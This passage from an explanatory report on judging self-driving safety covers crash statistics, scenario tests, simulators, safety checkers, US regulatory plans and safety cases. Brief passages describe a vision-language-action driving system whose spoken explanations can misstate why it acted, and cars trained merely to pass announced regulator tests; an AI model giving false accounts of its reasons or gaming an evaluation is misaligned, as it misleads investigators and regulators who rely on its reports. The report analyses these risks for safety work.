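Self-driving cars could also be compared with people who drive for a living. Waymo considers this comparison potentially useful but knows of no public data on ride-hailing drivers that cover a wide range of outcomes. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) did compare driverless cars with Uber drivers in San Francisco, using mileage from California's regulator. Waymo had by then reported only about one million driverless miles in its pilot service, so the study is of little use for judging today's fleet. A regulator with access to ride-hailing records could repeat the study with far more miles.

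Hawkins (2026) reported in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that some safety advocates call Waymo's data incomplete. Waymo points out that a crash counts if another vehicle hits one of its stopped cars. But crash data leave out cases where a robotaxi blocks an ambulance without touching anything, even if the patient reaches hospital ten minutes late as a result.

### Old software and new roads

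Waymo's totals combine every driverless mile it has driven, under many versions of its software. The company defends this as normal practice, since researchers who evaluate emergency braking also combine several manufacturers' systems. Combining versions is a fair way to measure how much good the service has done so far, but a regulator deciding whether to allow next month's release needs to know how safe that particular version is.

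Waymo's safety record has been steady enough to give some reason to expect it to continue. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* reported 13 airbag crashes against an expected 78 by the end of 2024, a reduction of 83%, and the reduction in June 2026 was 82%. Subtracting Waymo's figures to March 2026 from those to June leaves roughly 50 million miles, with between 20 and 35 injury crashes where the benchmark predicts about 160. The newest quarter was therefore about as good as the whole record, although late reports could still change that result.

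A single release is much harder to judge. One that stays on the road for four weeks covers about 16 million miles. At Waymo's past rates, it would have on average 11 injury crashes and 0.2 serious ones. A release that doubled the rate of injury crashes would probably stand out within the month, with about 21 instead of 11. A release that doubled only the serious ones would probably cause none in that time, and the company might need years to notice the change, by which time it would have replaced the software. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) recommends some road testing for each version, because reliability does not always improve from one version to the next. Waymo's school-bus fault supports this advice, since the update that caused it made an existing feature worse.

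Evidence from one city seems to carry over to another reasonably well. In Atlanta, Waymo's cars had 86% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over their first 5.4 million miles. Carol Flannagan, a research professor at the University of Michigan, said in Waymo's June update that the consistency of results across locations supports the conclusions. But we can learn very little from Atlanta's record on serious injuries. Waymo had none, compared with about 1.2 expected for human drivers, but a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would still have a 30% chance of having none.

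Moving to freeways is a bigger step than moving to a new city. The hub's comparison covers only surface streets, because Waymo has few freeway miles. A car at 65 mph has nearly seven times the energy it has at 25 mph, and freeways have hazards that are rare in town, such as the coned-off lanes that Waymo's cars drove into in 2026. People also crash less often per mile on freeways, so a company needs more miles there to show that its cars do better. Quartz (2026) reported that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. The 271 million miles are therefore strong evidence about mapped city streets with little snow, but weak evidence about other roads.

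### Tesla's figures

Tesla publishes the average distance between collisions for cars using Full Self-Driving (Supervised). Despite its name, this is a level 2 assistance system, so a person is watching the road. If the software steers towards a cyclist and the driver grabs the wheel, that mile still counts as safe. The figures measure how well the software and a human drive together, which is useful to someone buying the car but can't show how the software would do alone.

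Tesla has announced 10 million autonomous miles for its robotaxis, but that total may include supervised miles, so nobody outside the company can calculate a driverless crash rate from it. According to IIHS, only Waymo voluntarily reports its driverless miles. Rule changes also make it harder to compare years. NHTSA changed its reporting requirements in June 2025, and Waymo (2025) had to publish notes explaining how it had adapted its figures.

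Ten million miles would be enough to detect a large reduction in injury crashes if Tesla published the details. On roads like those Waymo uses in Austin, human drivers would have about 32 injury crashes over that distance. A fleet with 80% fewer would have six or seven, an obvious difference. Serious-injury crashes would still be too rare to compare, since human drivers would have fewer than two. To allow the injury-crash comparison, Tesla would have to report driverless and supervised miles separately for each city and identify which crashes happened in each mode.

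### Leading indicators

Because serious crashes are so rare, companies and regulators also want measurements that give earlier warning, known as leading indicators. A common one is headway, the time a car needs to reach the point where the vehicle ahead is now. At 30 metres per second, a gap of 39 metres gives a headway of 1.3 seconds and a gap of 20 metres gives about 0.7 seconds. Another indicator is time to collision, the gap divided by the speed at which it is shrinking. Hard braking and near misses are also leading indicators.

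Their advantage is that they are common. Suppose that Waymo's cars brake hard to avoid a collision 100 times for every injury crash. In four weeks, the fleet would record about 11 injury crashes and 1,100 hard-braking events. Chance would rarely move the hard-braking total by more than 65, so a 10% increase would be visible. But the number of injury crashes could easily be five or eighteen without any change in the software.

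An indicator is useful only if it predicts crashes, and one that works for human drivers may not work for an ADS. A headway of 0.7 seconds is dangerous for a person who takes a second to react. It is less dangerous for a computer that reacts much faster, though hard braking may still be uncomfortable for passengers, and the driver behind still reacts at human speed. Developers can also improve an indicator without making the car safer. For example, they can reduce hard braking by making the car brake less, but it may then hit a child it could have avoided.

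A company with enough miles can test whether an indicator such as hard braking predicts crashes by checking whether the neighbourhoods or software releases with more of it later had more crashes. It should choose the indicator before looking at the crash data, because out of hundreds of candidates, a few will probably correlate with crashes by chance.

Indicators based on distance and braking also miss some kinds of bad driving. A car that illegally passes a stopped school bus at 10 mph may keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead and never brake hard. A developer therefore has to count broken rules, even when nobody was near enough to be hurt, as well as close calls.

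## Scenario tests, simulation and the checking of learned software

In a scenario test, engineers create a difficult situation on a closed track or in a simulator and check the car's response against a condition they set beforehand. A test fleet may drive on public roads for months before a child runs out from between two parked vans at dusk, but a simulator can produce that event a thousand times in an afternoon.

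Schwammberger and colleagues describe a trade-off between coverage and realism, with mathematical proofs at one end, physical tests at the other and simulation in between. A proof covers every case its model allows, while a test covers only the cases somebody ran. Real traffic includes situations that nobody thought to test, at their natural frequency.

### From "yield" to a pass condition

Suppose engineers want to test whether a car yields to a pedestrian who may step into the road. They choose the quantities that could matter and give each a range. Picking one value from each range then gives a test that others can repeat. The numbers here are invented:

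| Parameter | Range | One test |
|---|---|---|
| Car's speed | 20 to 50 km/h | 40 km/h |
| Distance to the pedestrian when she steps out | 5 to 60 m | 20 m |
| Her speed | 0 to 3 m/s | 1.5 m/s |
| Time she is in view beforehand | 0 to 5 s | 1 s |
| Road surface | dry to icy | wet |

If the car reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s² on the wet road, it stops after about 16 metres and passes the test with 4 metres to spare. If she steps out 15 metres ahead, the car hits her at about 11 km/h. If she steps out 5 metres ahead, the car hits her before it has begun to brake.

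Almost any car would fail the last case if passing required "no contact", so engineers often require only that the car do as well as a reference driver. But starting every test at 40 km/h removes the car's most important decision, which is how fast to approach. A careful driver might have slowed to 25 km/h on seeing a woman at the kerb looking at her phone. A better test lets the car approach from 200 metres away and choose its own speed. In some runs the pedestrian should stay on the kerb, because otherwise a car that stops for everyone on the pavement would get a perfect score.

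### Ten billion versions of one event

Five parameters with ten values each make 100,000 tests. A realistic list would also include the light, the slope, her height, her clothing and whatever blocks the car's view of her. These ten parameters make 10 billion tests. If each test takes 10 seconds, 1,000 computers would take more than three years to run them, for one kind of event and one version of the software. Adding a second pedestrian with five parameters multiplies the total by 100,000. Even then, the tests could miss a failure that occurs only at values between the ones tested.

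Engineers call this parameter explosion. In *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022) explain that Waymo deals with it by picking cases to represent many others. For example, if a car pulls out of a driveway into the nearest lane, it probably makes no difference whether the road has two lanes in that direction or five, so testers need only one version. This is sensible, but each choice assumes that the omitted detail doesn't matter, which is hard to know with learned perception. A network might recognise a white van more reliably than a van covered in advertising.

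### Where scenarios come from

Waymo lists road users, manoeuvres and road features, and combines them systematically into test scenarios. Engineers remove combinations that lie outside the ODD or can't lead to a conflict, such as two oncoming cars that both turn right. They compare the rest with crash records to check whether any known crash type is missing. Police records contain little detail about the seconds before a crash, so Waymo also uses video of ordinary people's crashes and near-crashes.

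Expanding to a new city changes which scenarios need testing. When Waymo prepared to expand from suburban Chandler, Arizona, to San Francisco and central Phoenix, it measured what its test cars encountered there. Groups of more than 20 pedestrians were 50 times as common in San Francisco as in Chandler, so testers added scenarios in which someone breaks away from a crowd. They also added one in which a person jumps off the back of a double-parked delivery truck.

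Adversarial search is another way to find failures. A program runs a scenario, measures how close the car came to a collision, changes the parameters to make things worse, and repeats this until the car fails. This can reveal weaknesses that no expert expected. But the program may also find unrealistic cases, such as a pedestrian who sprints backwards into the car, and the number of failures it finds depends mostly on how long it runs. Kusano and colleagues add that the search produces different scenarios for each software release, which makes releases hard to compare. Waymo compares releases on a fixed set of scenarios and looks for unknown failures by other methods.

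### Making rare events common

Importance sampling can estimate how often a car would crash in real traffic, which neither a fixed list of scenarios nor an adversarial search shows. Engineers make dangerous events more common in the simulation than in reality, then adjust the estimated crash rate to account for the difference.

Suppose a pedestrian steps out late in 1 of every 1,000 encounters, and the car hits her in 1 of every 100 of those cases and in no others. That is one collision in 100,000 encounters, so a simulator that copied real traffic would need about a million encounters to produce ten collisions. Engineers instead make pedestrians step out late in half of all runs. Of 2,000 runs, 1,000 include a late step-out and about ten end in a collision. Late step-outs are 500 times as common in these runs as in reality, so engineers count each collision as 1/500 of a collision. That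 gives 0.02 collisions in 2,000 encounters, which is the same rate of one in 100,000, estimated from 2,000 runs instead of a million.

The accuracy of the estimate depends on the figure of 1 in 1,000, which has to come from real traffic. If pedestrians step out late in 1 of every 500 encounters, the true risk is twice the estimate. The method also works badly if engineers have misjudged which situations are dangerous. Suppose the car has an unknown fault that makes it hit someone in 1 of every 10,000 ordinary encounters. That fault would cause ten times as many collisions as the late step-outs, but there is about a 90% chance that it wouldn't show up in the 1,000 ordinary runs.

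In busy traffic, engineers can't easily say which moments are dangerous. Feng and colleagues addressed this in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023). They trained the simulated drivers around the test car to drive normally most of the time and do something dangerous when it mattered most. Nearly all moments in ordinary driving are uneventful and add nothing to this training, so the researchers removed them from the data. They then corrected the results for the extra danger, as in the example above. They reported that, for a real car on a test track among virtual vehicles, the method was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary testing.

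Later work builds on this. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) uses dense reinforcement learning to adapt the test traffic to the car. Because crashes are rare, *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) scores the risk throughout a simulated drive, giving a learning program useful feedback even when nothing goes wrong. These methods reduce the computing needed, but they can't correct a simulator that misrepresents how people drive or what the sensors detect.

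### Waymo's collision-avoidance tests

Kusano and colleagues, all of whom worked at Waymo, give the most detailed public account of a company's scenario tests. The tests cover situations in which another road user does something surprising and the car must brake or swerve urgently. Waymo compares its ADS with NIEON, its attentive reference driver. It runs NIEON three times in each scenario, once only braking, once braking and steering left, and once braking and steering right, and keeps the best result. A real driver would have to choose one of these responses without knowing the outcome.

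Waymo used more than 13,000 scenarios for San Francisco and Phoenix, 48% of them with a pedestrian or cyclist, and sorted them into 35 groups by type of conflict. To pass, the ADS had to do at least as well as NIEON in every group, on both the number of collisions and the number likely to cause serious injury. A good result with cars therefore couldn't make up for a poor one with cyclists. Waymo also raised the standard for scenarios with pedestrians and cyclists by making NIEON respond faster in them. The ADS passed in every group.

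Waymo then checked whether the scenarios covered what its cars met on the road. It reviewed 419 cases in which a test driver had taken over and a simulation showed that the car would otherwise have been in a collision that someone else started. The test set had nothing similar to 106 of them, or about a quarter. Nearly half of those 106 involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in unfamiliar ways. Waymo added scenarios to fill the gaps. Most of the situations were already in the set, as Kusano and colleagues note, but a quarter is a lot to miss for a company with more than ten years of road experience. A developer without a large test fleet would have had no way to discover the gap.

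The scenarios aren't weighted by how often they occur, so nobody can turn the results into a crash rate. The tests also leave out sensor failures and crashes that result from the car's own evasive action, such as a rear-end collision after it brakes hard. Most importantly, they weren't designed to catch faults like the one with school buses, where nobody else had done anything surprising.

### When to believe a simulator

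Companies drive far more miles in simulation than on the road. In a presentation for Waymo, *Carefully managing risk as we scale*, Victor reported tens of billions of simulated miles, compared with tens of millions of real ones. The value of simulated miles depends on how well the simulator predicts what the real car would do.

Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of simulator error in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*. False confidence, the greater danger to the public, arises when a simulator is easier than reality and the car passes tests it would fail on the road. False alarms arise when the simulator is harder than reality or simply wrong, and engineers waste time on faults the car doesn't have.

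The basic check of a simulator is to drive the real car through a situation on a track, recreate the situation in the simulator with the same software, and compare the two drives. Waymo does this with about 70 scenarios before each launch of a driverless service, using soft dummies in place of pedestrians and cyclists. The simulator passes if it produces at least as many collisions as the track tests and if the simulated car is level with or ahead of the real one in most runs, which means that it brakes no earlier.

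This is a sensible guard against false confidence, but 70 scenarios are only about half a per cent of the 13,000. They also leave out high-speed conflicts with other vehicles, which are too dangerous to stage. Comparing totals can also hide errors. If the simulator predicts six collisions and the real car has five, the simulator meets the first condition even if none of the five happened in a scenario where it predicted a collision.

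A simulator's errors differ from one scenario to the next, so engineers can't summarise them in a single accuracy figure. The same simulator may reproduce braking on dry asphalt almost perfectly but get wet leaves or a low sun wrong. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) makes this point about simulated rain. Besides setting the right rainfall rate, testers need to check that the rain is realistic and that the perception software responds to it as it does to real rain. Lambertenghi (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, compared a real model-sized vehicle, tested indoors, with its digital copy and found conditions in which failures in one kind of test did not appear in another. This shows that the problem exists, but not how large it is for a full-sized car.

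Research on the subject tends to check one thing at a time. Of the 235 studies Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed, only 61 measured more than one of sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle motion and safety outcomes. A developer can make simulated images more realistic without learning whether the car would now pass or fail the same tests in simulation as on the road.

Many simulations replay recorded sensor data to test new versions of the software. If the new version brakes earlier than the car that made the recording, the simulated car's cameras would be in a different place, and the recording doesn't show the view from there. Newer simulators can use neural networks to reconstruct a street from recordings and compute how it would look from another position, or to generate a scene that no car recorded.

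The results can look very real, but their errors can be harder to trace than those of a conventional simulator, where an engineer can often find the formula that got a reflection wrong. A learned simulator is also probably least reliable in rare scenes, because it had few examples to learn from, and rare scenes are the main reason to simulate. It may also have learned from the same recordings as the driving software. If those recordings contain hardly any wheelchair users at night, the simulator may draw them badly and the software may never have learned to recognise them, yet the tests could show no problem.

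### Why proof stops at the camera

Engineers can prove things about a planner because its inputs have clear meanings. The rule "Never enter the junction if an oncoming car is less than 5 seconds away", for example, refers to positions and speeds. Perception software instead receives millions of numbers from a camera, which give the brightness and colour of each pixel. To prove that the software finds every pedestrian, engineers would first have to specify which sets of pixel values contain a pedestrian.

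Nobody can write an exact definition of what a pedestrian looks like. "An upright shape with a head and two legs" excludes a person in a wheelchair and a child with only their feet visible beneath a van, and it includes a life-sized advertisement on the side of a bus. Developers train networks on labelled examples because they have no such definition. The problem is worse than the open texture of legal rules, because nobody can describe even the clearest picture of a pedestrian in terms of pixels.

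Mathematicians can prove narrower claims about a network, for instance that changing every pixel in a particular photograph by up to 1% will not stop it from detecting the pedestrian. Such a proof is useful against small disturbances, but it doesn't cover a photograph of the same pedestrian carrying a large box.

So developers measure perception instead, by counting how many pedestrians the network misses in labelled images. This figure is easy to misread. Suppose the network misses a pedestrian in 1% of images. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing the same pedestrian in ten images in a row would be 1 in 100 billion billion. But whatever hides the pedestrian in the first image, such as a dark coat against a dark hedge, is probably still there in the tenth, so the real chance is likely to be much higher.

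Proofs remain useful for the rest of the system as long as engineers test the assumptions behind them. Schwammberger and colleagues suggest concentrating simulation at the limits of those assumptions. If a proof holds only when the car's estimate of an oncoming vehicle's speed is accurate to within 5%, testers should look for conditions in which the error reaches 6%.

### A simple checker for a complicated planner

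A common compromise is to leave a learned planner unproved and have a simpler checker approve each path, using the RSS distance or a fail-safe manoeuvre like Pek and Althoff's.

*Weakly Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Highway Driving via Virtual Safety Cages* (2021) describes using simple rules, called "safety cages", to supervise a network while it learns to follow another vehicle. In up to ten hours of simulated driving, a small network trained without the cages failed to drive safely. The same network trained with them had no collisions but came close to one, with a headway of 0.79 seconds at one point.

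A checker works best when the car has interpreted the scene correctly but planned the wrong action. For example, a separate rule against moving past an extended stop arm could have kept Waymo's cars behind the school buses they had already stopped for.

A checker that reviews the planner's proposals fails when both rely on the same incorrect perception data. Suppose a pale trailer stands across the road under a bright sky, and the perception system doesn't detect it. The planner proposes to continue at 80 km/h, and the checker approves because the nearest detected object is 150 metres away. The car hits the trailer even though both programs worked as designed.

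Designers can give the checker its own sensors. For example, it could use a separate lidar and make the car brake for anything solid in its path. That would detect the trailer without recognising it. But this rule can also make the car brake for a cloud of steam or an overhanging branch, and it doesn't help with a child who is still on the pavement. Separate sensors can also fail together. If perception misses an important object once in 10,000 encounters and the checker once in 1,000, independent failures would coincide once in 10 million. If a tenth of the perception failures come from something that also makes the checker miss the object, such as heavy spray, both fail about once in 100,000 encounters, a hundred times as often as if their failures were independent.

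### End-to-end systems and their explanations

An end-to-end system may not produce a list of objects, so a checker needs its own perception. In October 2026, Japan raised wider concerns about end-to-end systems in the UN group that works on the rules for automated driving. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the paper describes these systems as responding flexibly to traffic and needing fewer detailed maps. Japan's concerns in the paper are that people can see little of how the system decides, that faults are hard to reproduce, and that investigators may be unable to find the cause of an accident.

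Faults are hard to reproduce because small differences in input can change a decision. A network normally gives the same output for exactly the same input, but in a moving car a camera image may arrive a few milliseconds later than it did the first time. If the system was close to switching between braking and continuing, that delay may change its decision. Faults are also hard to repair, because retraining a single large network to handle cyclists better may change how it turns left. Engineers therefore have to repeat every test.

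Japan proposes that the group identify the issues, discuss whether these systems need requirements of their own, and then amend the rules. The proposal does not yet include any tests or limits. Meanwhile, the current version of the regulation, which may take effect in January 2027, will apply to these systems.

A vision-language-action system adds language to this design. It takes camera images and instructions such as "overtake the bus", and produces driving commands and an explanation in words. The explanations could help an investigator, but only if they are true. A car might report that it is slowing for a pedestrian when it is actually responding to the brake lights of the car ahead. The explanation sounds right because the system learned from sentences people wrote about similar scenes. Testers can check it in a simulator by removing the pedestrian and running the scene again. If the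 car still slows down in the same way, the pedestrian was probably not the reason.

In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) tried to build a safety case for one such system, a camera-only research model called SimLingo. They concentrated on the danger, absent in older systems, that a passenger may ask for something unsafe, such as reversing when someone is behind the car. They worked out what a harmful instruction could lead to in nine driving situations, including junctions, lane changes and reversing. In the safety case, they then claim that SimLingo rejects dangerous instructions and accepts safe ones.

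Both claims are necessary, because a car that refused every instruction would satisfy the first. Both can also be tested, which is an improvement on asking whether the system "understands" its passengers. But an instruction to overtake may be safe now and dangerous three seconds later, so testers have to judge it together with the traffic.

The study applies only to the CARLA simulator, and some of its reasoning fits only that setting. One reason it gives for accepting safe instructions is that SimLingo would otherwise collect too many penalty points, which matter in a simulator's ranking but not on a street. It also lists commenting on the driving scene among SimLingo's functions, but a comment can describe the scene correctly and still give the wrong reason for the car's action. Yu and colleagues leave explainability, ambiguous instructions and deliberate attempts to mislead the system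 for later work. The study is a useful plan for a safety case, but it provides no evidence that any such car is safe on a real road.

### The American plan for "behavioral competencies"

The US regulator, NHTSA, wants to test what a car does, whatever software is inside it. Its *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) asked for comments on how to define and assess the safety of an automated driving system objectively. On 10 March 2026 the agency announced that it was starting to write performance requirements. It expects this work to lead to one or more federal safety standards, according to its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026).

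The plan is to identify "behavioral competencies", things a self-driving car must be able to do, and a test to measure each. Officials want to finish before President Trump's current term ends in January 2029, Claims Journal reported. Separately, NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on roadworks and on dealing with emergency crews. It will take comments on the topics until at least July 2027, so neither effort will produce a binding test soon.

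Tests of this kind would be a good way to check for many of the failures of 2025 and 2026. A regulator can set out cones, park a school bus with its stop arm extended or have an officer hold up a hand, and in each case the right response is clear. American law also requires the tests to be objective and to allow manufacturers to make sure that their vehicles comply.

That requirement makes it easier to train a car just to pass the test. If NHTSA announces that a dummy will step out 20 metres ahead at 1.5 metres per second, a developer can put thousands of simulated copies of that dummy into the training data. The car may then pass without getting any better at avoiding children. Carmakers have responded to crash tests in a similar way. In 2016 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety ran its front-corner crash test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had earned its top rating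 on the driver's side. Only one would have earned the same rating on both sides.

Training to a test does no harm if the test is broad enough. Someone who prepares for a driving test by parking in many streets and between many cars has learned to park. NHTSA could publish the ranges of test conditions, require the car to pass throughout them, and choose the exact values at random on the day of the test. If it required a car to pass 50 such tests, a car that fails 1 test in 20 would pass all 50 only about 8% of the time, while one that fails 1 in 1,000 would do so about 95% of the time.

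The manufacturer of the better car would still fail occasionally, so this approach would not give manufacturers the certainty Morrison wants for them. With learned software, they can have certainty about a few fixed tests or high confidence about a wide range of situations. High confidence about a wide range protects the public better, though it is harder to write into an American safety standard.

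The agency would also have to decide what happens after a software update. A Waymo car that had passed a stop-arm test in July 2025 could have failed it in September, after the release that caused the school-bus fault. Manufacturers can't test every release on a track, so they would have to repeat most of the tests in simulation, and NHTSA would need its own grounds for trusting the simulators' results.

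## The safety case: claims, arguments and evidence

A company deciding whether to release new software may have crash records from 50 million miles, results from 13,000 simulated conflicts and a proof about its planner. None of these alone shows that the cars are safe enough. Somebody has to explain why the evidence as a whole supports that conclusion. A safety case is that explanation together with the evidence.

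*The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) uses the definition of a safety case from UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products. The argument has to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid", and it covers one application in one environment. A safety case for robotaxis in Phoenix therefore doesn't cover the same cars in Boston, where it snows.

### Checklists, safety reports and management systems

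A checklist records whether people have done certain tasks, such as testing the brakes or training the staff, but it doesn't explain why those tasks are enough. In *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026) write that carmakers used to make the case for safety by collecting the documents that standards require, and that this no longer works for an ADS. Checklists are still useful for simpler operations. Aurora (2022), an American developer of driverless trucks, uses them when people drive its vehicles manually or test them on closed tracks.

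Companies publish safety reports to explain their approach to safety. Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) is a voluntary self-assessment of the kind NHTSA encourages. It states, for example, that the trucks have redundant steering and braking. To check that the backup brakes work, readers would need the test records, which belong in the safety case.

A safety management system is the set of standing processes a company uses to find risks, decide what to do about them and follow up. When a remote assistant reports a near miss, these processes determine who investigates it and by when. The safety case must then explain why the car is acceptably safe given what the investigator found. A case normally also includes claims about the management system, because a company that ignores near misses can't be relied on to report its test results fully.

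Safety cases come from dangerous British industries. Wagner and Carlan trace them to 1989 rules that required chemical plants to explain in writing how they controlled their hazards. Offshore oil followed after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea killed 167 people in 1988. Lord Cullen's inquiry recommended safety cases for offshore installations in 1990, and British defence adopted them in the mid-1990s, according to a timeline by Lieu (2021). The approach suits industries where the operator understands the plant much better than any inspector does, so the operator has to make the argument and the inspector looks for flaws in it.

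### The parts of a case

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a statement that is either true or false. Evidence, such as test results or recorded drives, establishes facts. An argument is the reasoning that leads from those facts, or from smaller claims, to a larger claim.

Context and assumptions limit what a claim means. Context defines the claim's terms, for example by listing the roads and weather in the ODD. An assumption is a statement accepted as true without support in the case, for example that other vehicles' brake lights work.

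Engineers often draw a safety case as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), with the main claim at the top. Rectangles contain claims, which GSN calls goals. Parallelograms contain strategies, which explain how the engineers split a claim into smaller ones, and circles refer to the evidence. Rounded boxes give the context, and ovals marked with an A give assumptions. A small diamond under a claim means that it still needs support, so readers can quickly find the unfinished parts. Companies don't have to use GSN, and Waymo sets out its claims in tables of ordinary language, while Aurora combines GSN with prose.

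Most of these arguments are inductive, meaning the evidence makes the conclusion probable but doesn't guarantee it. Wagner and Carlan call an argument valid if its premises would give enough confidence in the conclusion, and sound if the premises are also true. A safety case can therefore become unsound after it is written, because a premise can stop being true. For example, if a school district buys buses with a new kind of stop arm, a premise about recognising stop arms may no longer hold. Koopman (2024) asks whether the usual definition of a safety case still works, because it refers to a "given operating environment" and real streets keep changing in ways nobody can fully define.

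### UL 4600 and the ISO standards

Underwriters Laboratories, an American safety organisation, published UL 4600 in 2020. The standard consists largely of prompts to consider particular issues. They cover risk analysis, design, testing, the reliability of software tools, data integrity and people other than drivers who interact with the car, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *UL 4600*. They also cover towing, charging and maintenance, which can hurt people even when the car isn't driving.

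For each prompt, the company has to argue that the risk is acceptable. The standard's scope, which GlobalSpec reproduces, does not require the car to provide full service in every situation. A car that pulls over in a hailstorm can comply if the company gives good reasons why pulling over is safe enough.

UL 4600 sets no pass mark for driving, such as a maximum crash rate or a minimum number of test miles, so it can apply equally to a four-stage planner and an end-to-end network. It also doesn't become outdated when the technology changes. The drawback is that two companies can comply while their cars drive very differently. Compliance is evidence that a company has thought about the hazards, but the company still has to show in its safety case how well the car handles them.

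Four ISO documents cover narrower subjects, and a company can use compliance with them to support parts of its case. ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a camera failing as the car approaches a school bus. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a fault, such as a low sun preventing a working camera from detecting the bus's stop arm. ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles, including learned software that recognises buses, and treats building the safety argument as work that lasts throughout the system's life. ISO/TS 5083 covers the design, verification and validation of a complete ADS.

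### A worked fragment: the stopped school bus

Suppose a robotaxi company in Austin wants to support the claim "The vehicle responds correctly to stopped school buses in its ODD". The company and its evidence are invented.

The engineers first define the context. The ODD is the city's streets with speed limits up to 45 mph, by day and by night. A "stopped school bus" has its red lights flashing, whether or not its stop arm is fully out. "Correctly" means that the car stops before it reaches the bus and waits until Texas law allows it to go, which is when the bus moves off, its lights stop flashing or its driver signals the car to proceed. The engineers assume that the lights on the bus work.

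Their strategy is to follow events in order, from seeing the bus to finding out about mistakes.

| Claim | Evidence | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: the car recognises a stopped school bus from at least 78 metres away | 3,000 recorded encounters without a miss, and track tests with the bus partly hidden | Unusual buses or difficult light |
| Legal interpretation: the software applies the right rule, and nothing else in the software overrides it (weakest link) | A lawyer's review of the rule, and a list of other rules that could conflict with it | Conflicts missing from the list |
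| Response: the car stops and stays stopped for as long as the rule requires | 10,000 simulated stops | The simulator may leave out something that makes the real car move |
| Fallback: a car that is unsure waits, and remote staff don't send it past the bus | Drills in which staff judge recorded scenes | A poor camera view, or a tired member of staff |
| Monitoring: the company finds every illegal passing within a day | An automatic search of all drives, with results checked against cameras on the buses | The search may miss the same buses as the car |

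The figure of 78 metres is the stopping distance at the speed limit. A car at 45 mph (20.1 metres per second) travels 10 metres in half a second of reaction time. If it then brakes gently, at 3 m/s², it needs another 67.5 metres to stop.

Each simulated stop has to continue until the bus has left, because Waymo's cars stopped for buses and then drove on. In some simulations the bus driver should wave the car past, and in others the bus driver should wave to a parent.

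Remote staff can make two kinds of mistake, and the drills should test for both. They might send the car past a bus that is letting children off, or keep it waiting half an hour behind an empty one. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman calls remote assistance "the unlikely hero" of unusual situations, but wants companies to take its effectiveness more seriously.

The monitoring claim needs evidence from outside the car, because a program that searches the perception system's records will miss any stop arm that the system missed during the drive. Suppose cameras on the buses record 20 illegal passings and the search finds 18 of them. The search then misses about one in ten, so the company can't claim to find every passing.

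The legal interpretation is the weakest part of the argument. The company can strengthen its claims about detection and response with more recorded encounters and more simulations, but it looks for conflicts between rules mainly by trying to think of them. In the summer of 2025, an engineer at Waymo could have listed police signals and approaching ambulances as possible conflicts and still overlooked the feature that kept the cars out of the way of buses.

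Making the cars safer would require changing their design, not just rewriting this part of the case. The engineers could add a simple checker, like those described earlier, that blocks any movement past an extended stop arm. In an unforeseen conflict, the car would then wait too long instead of driving past children. The possible need for such changes is a good reason to start writing the argument early, as Loba and colleagues recommend. A team that writes it just before release tends to build it around the evidence it already has, and may find a weakness too late to redesign anything.

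The check works only if the car has seen the stop arm, so the main remaining risk is that the car misses it. By the same calculation as for miles without a death, 3,000 encounters without a miss give 95% confidence that the car misses fewer than 1 in 1,000. A fleet that meets 1,000 stopped buses a week could still pass one illegally every week. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 encounters without a miss, so the company would also need another kind of evidence, such as evidence from a second sensor system that detects buses independently.

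### Waymo's hazard layers and release criteria

Waymo has published the method behind its safety case but not the case itself. In 2023, Favarò and colleagues described their account as "a methods paper, not a results paper". The case covers the whole taxi service, including remote assistance and roadside help, and sorts its hazards into three layers:

- Architectural hazards come from the design of the vehicle platform, such as a blind spot between two sensors.
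- Behavioural hazards come from how the car drives, such as passing too close to a cyclist.
- In-service operational hazards come from running the service, such as an intruder getting into a car.

Waymo further divides behavioural hazards by how severe the harm could be, whether the car started the conflict or responded to it, and whether everything on the car was working. It also treats obeying traffic rules, avoiding conflicts and avoiding collisions as separate categories, and distinguishes single events from overall rates. Engineers can use these divisions to check which combinations their tests cover. For example, the collision-avoidance tests leave out conflicts that the car starts, such as illegally passing a school bus.

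The 2023 paper also describes how confidence in the cars should change over time. During development, confidence depends on careful engineering. Before a release, Waymo uses simulation and the record of earlier versions to predict how the cars will perform. After the release, it compares the prediction with what happens on the road. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) states that the company repeats its analysis for safety-relevant software updates, new areas and new vehicles.

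Waymo's twelve release criteria, which Favarò and colleagues published in May 2025, cover driving performance, cybersecurity, hazard analysis and the testing of written requirements. They also cover how the company handles software bugs, unresolved risks and problems that appear in service. Several therefore assess how thoroughly people have done their work rather than how the car drives.

The criterion on traffic rules has three parts. Waymo identifies the rules that apply and turns them into requirements it can test. The software must then reach a minimum score in each group of scenarios. For the most important rules, Waymo also predicts how often the cars will comply on the road and compares the prediction with a target.

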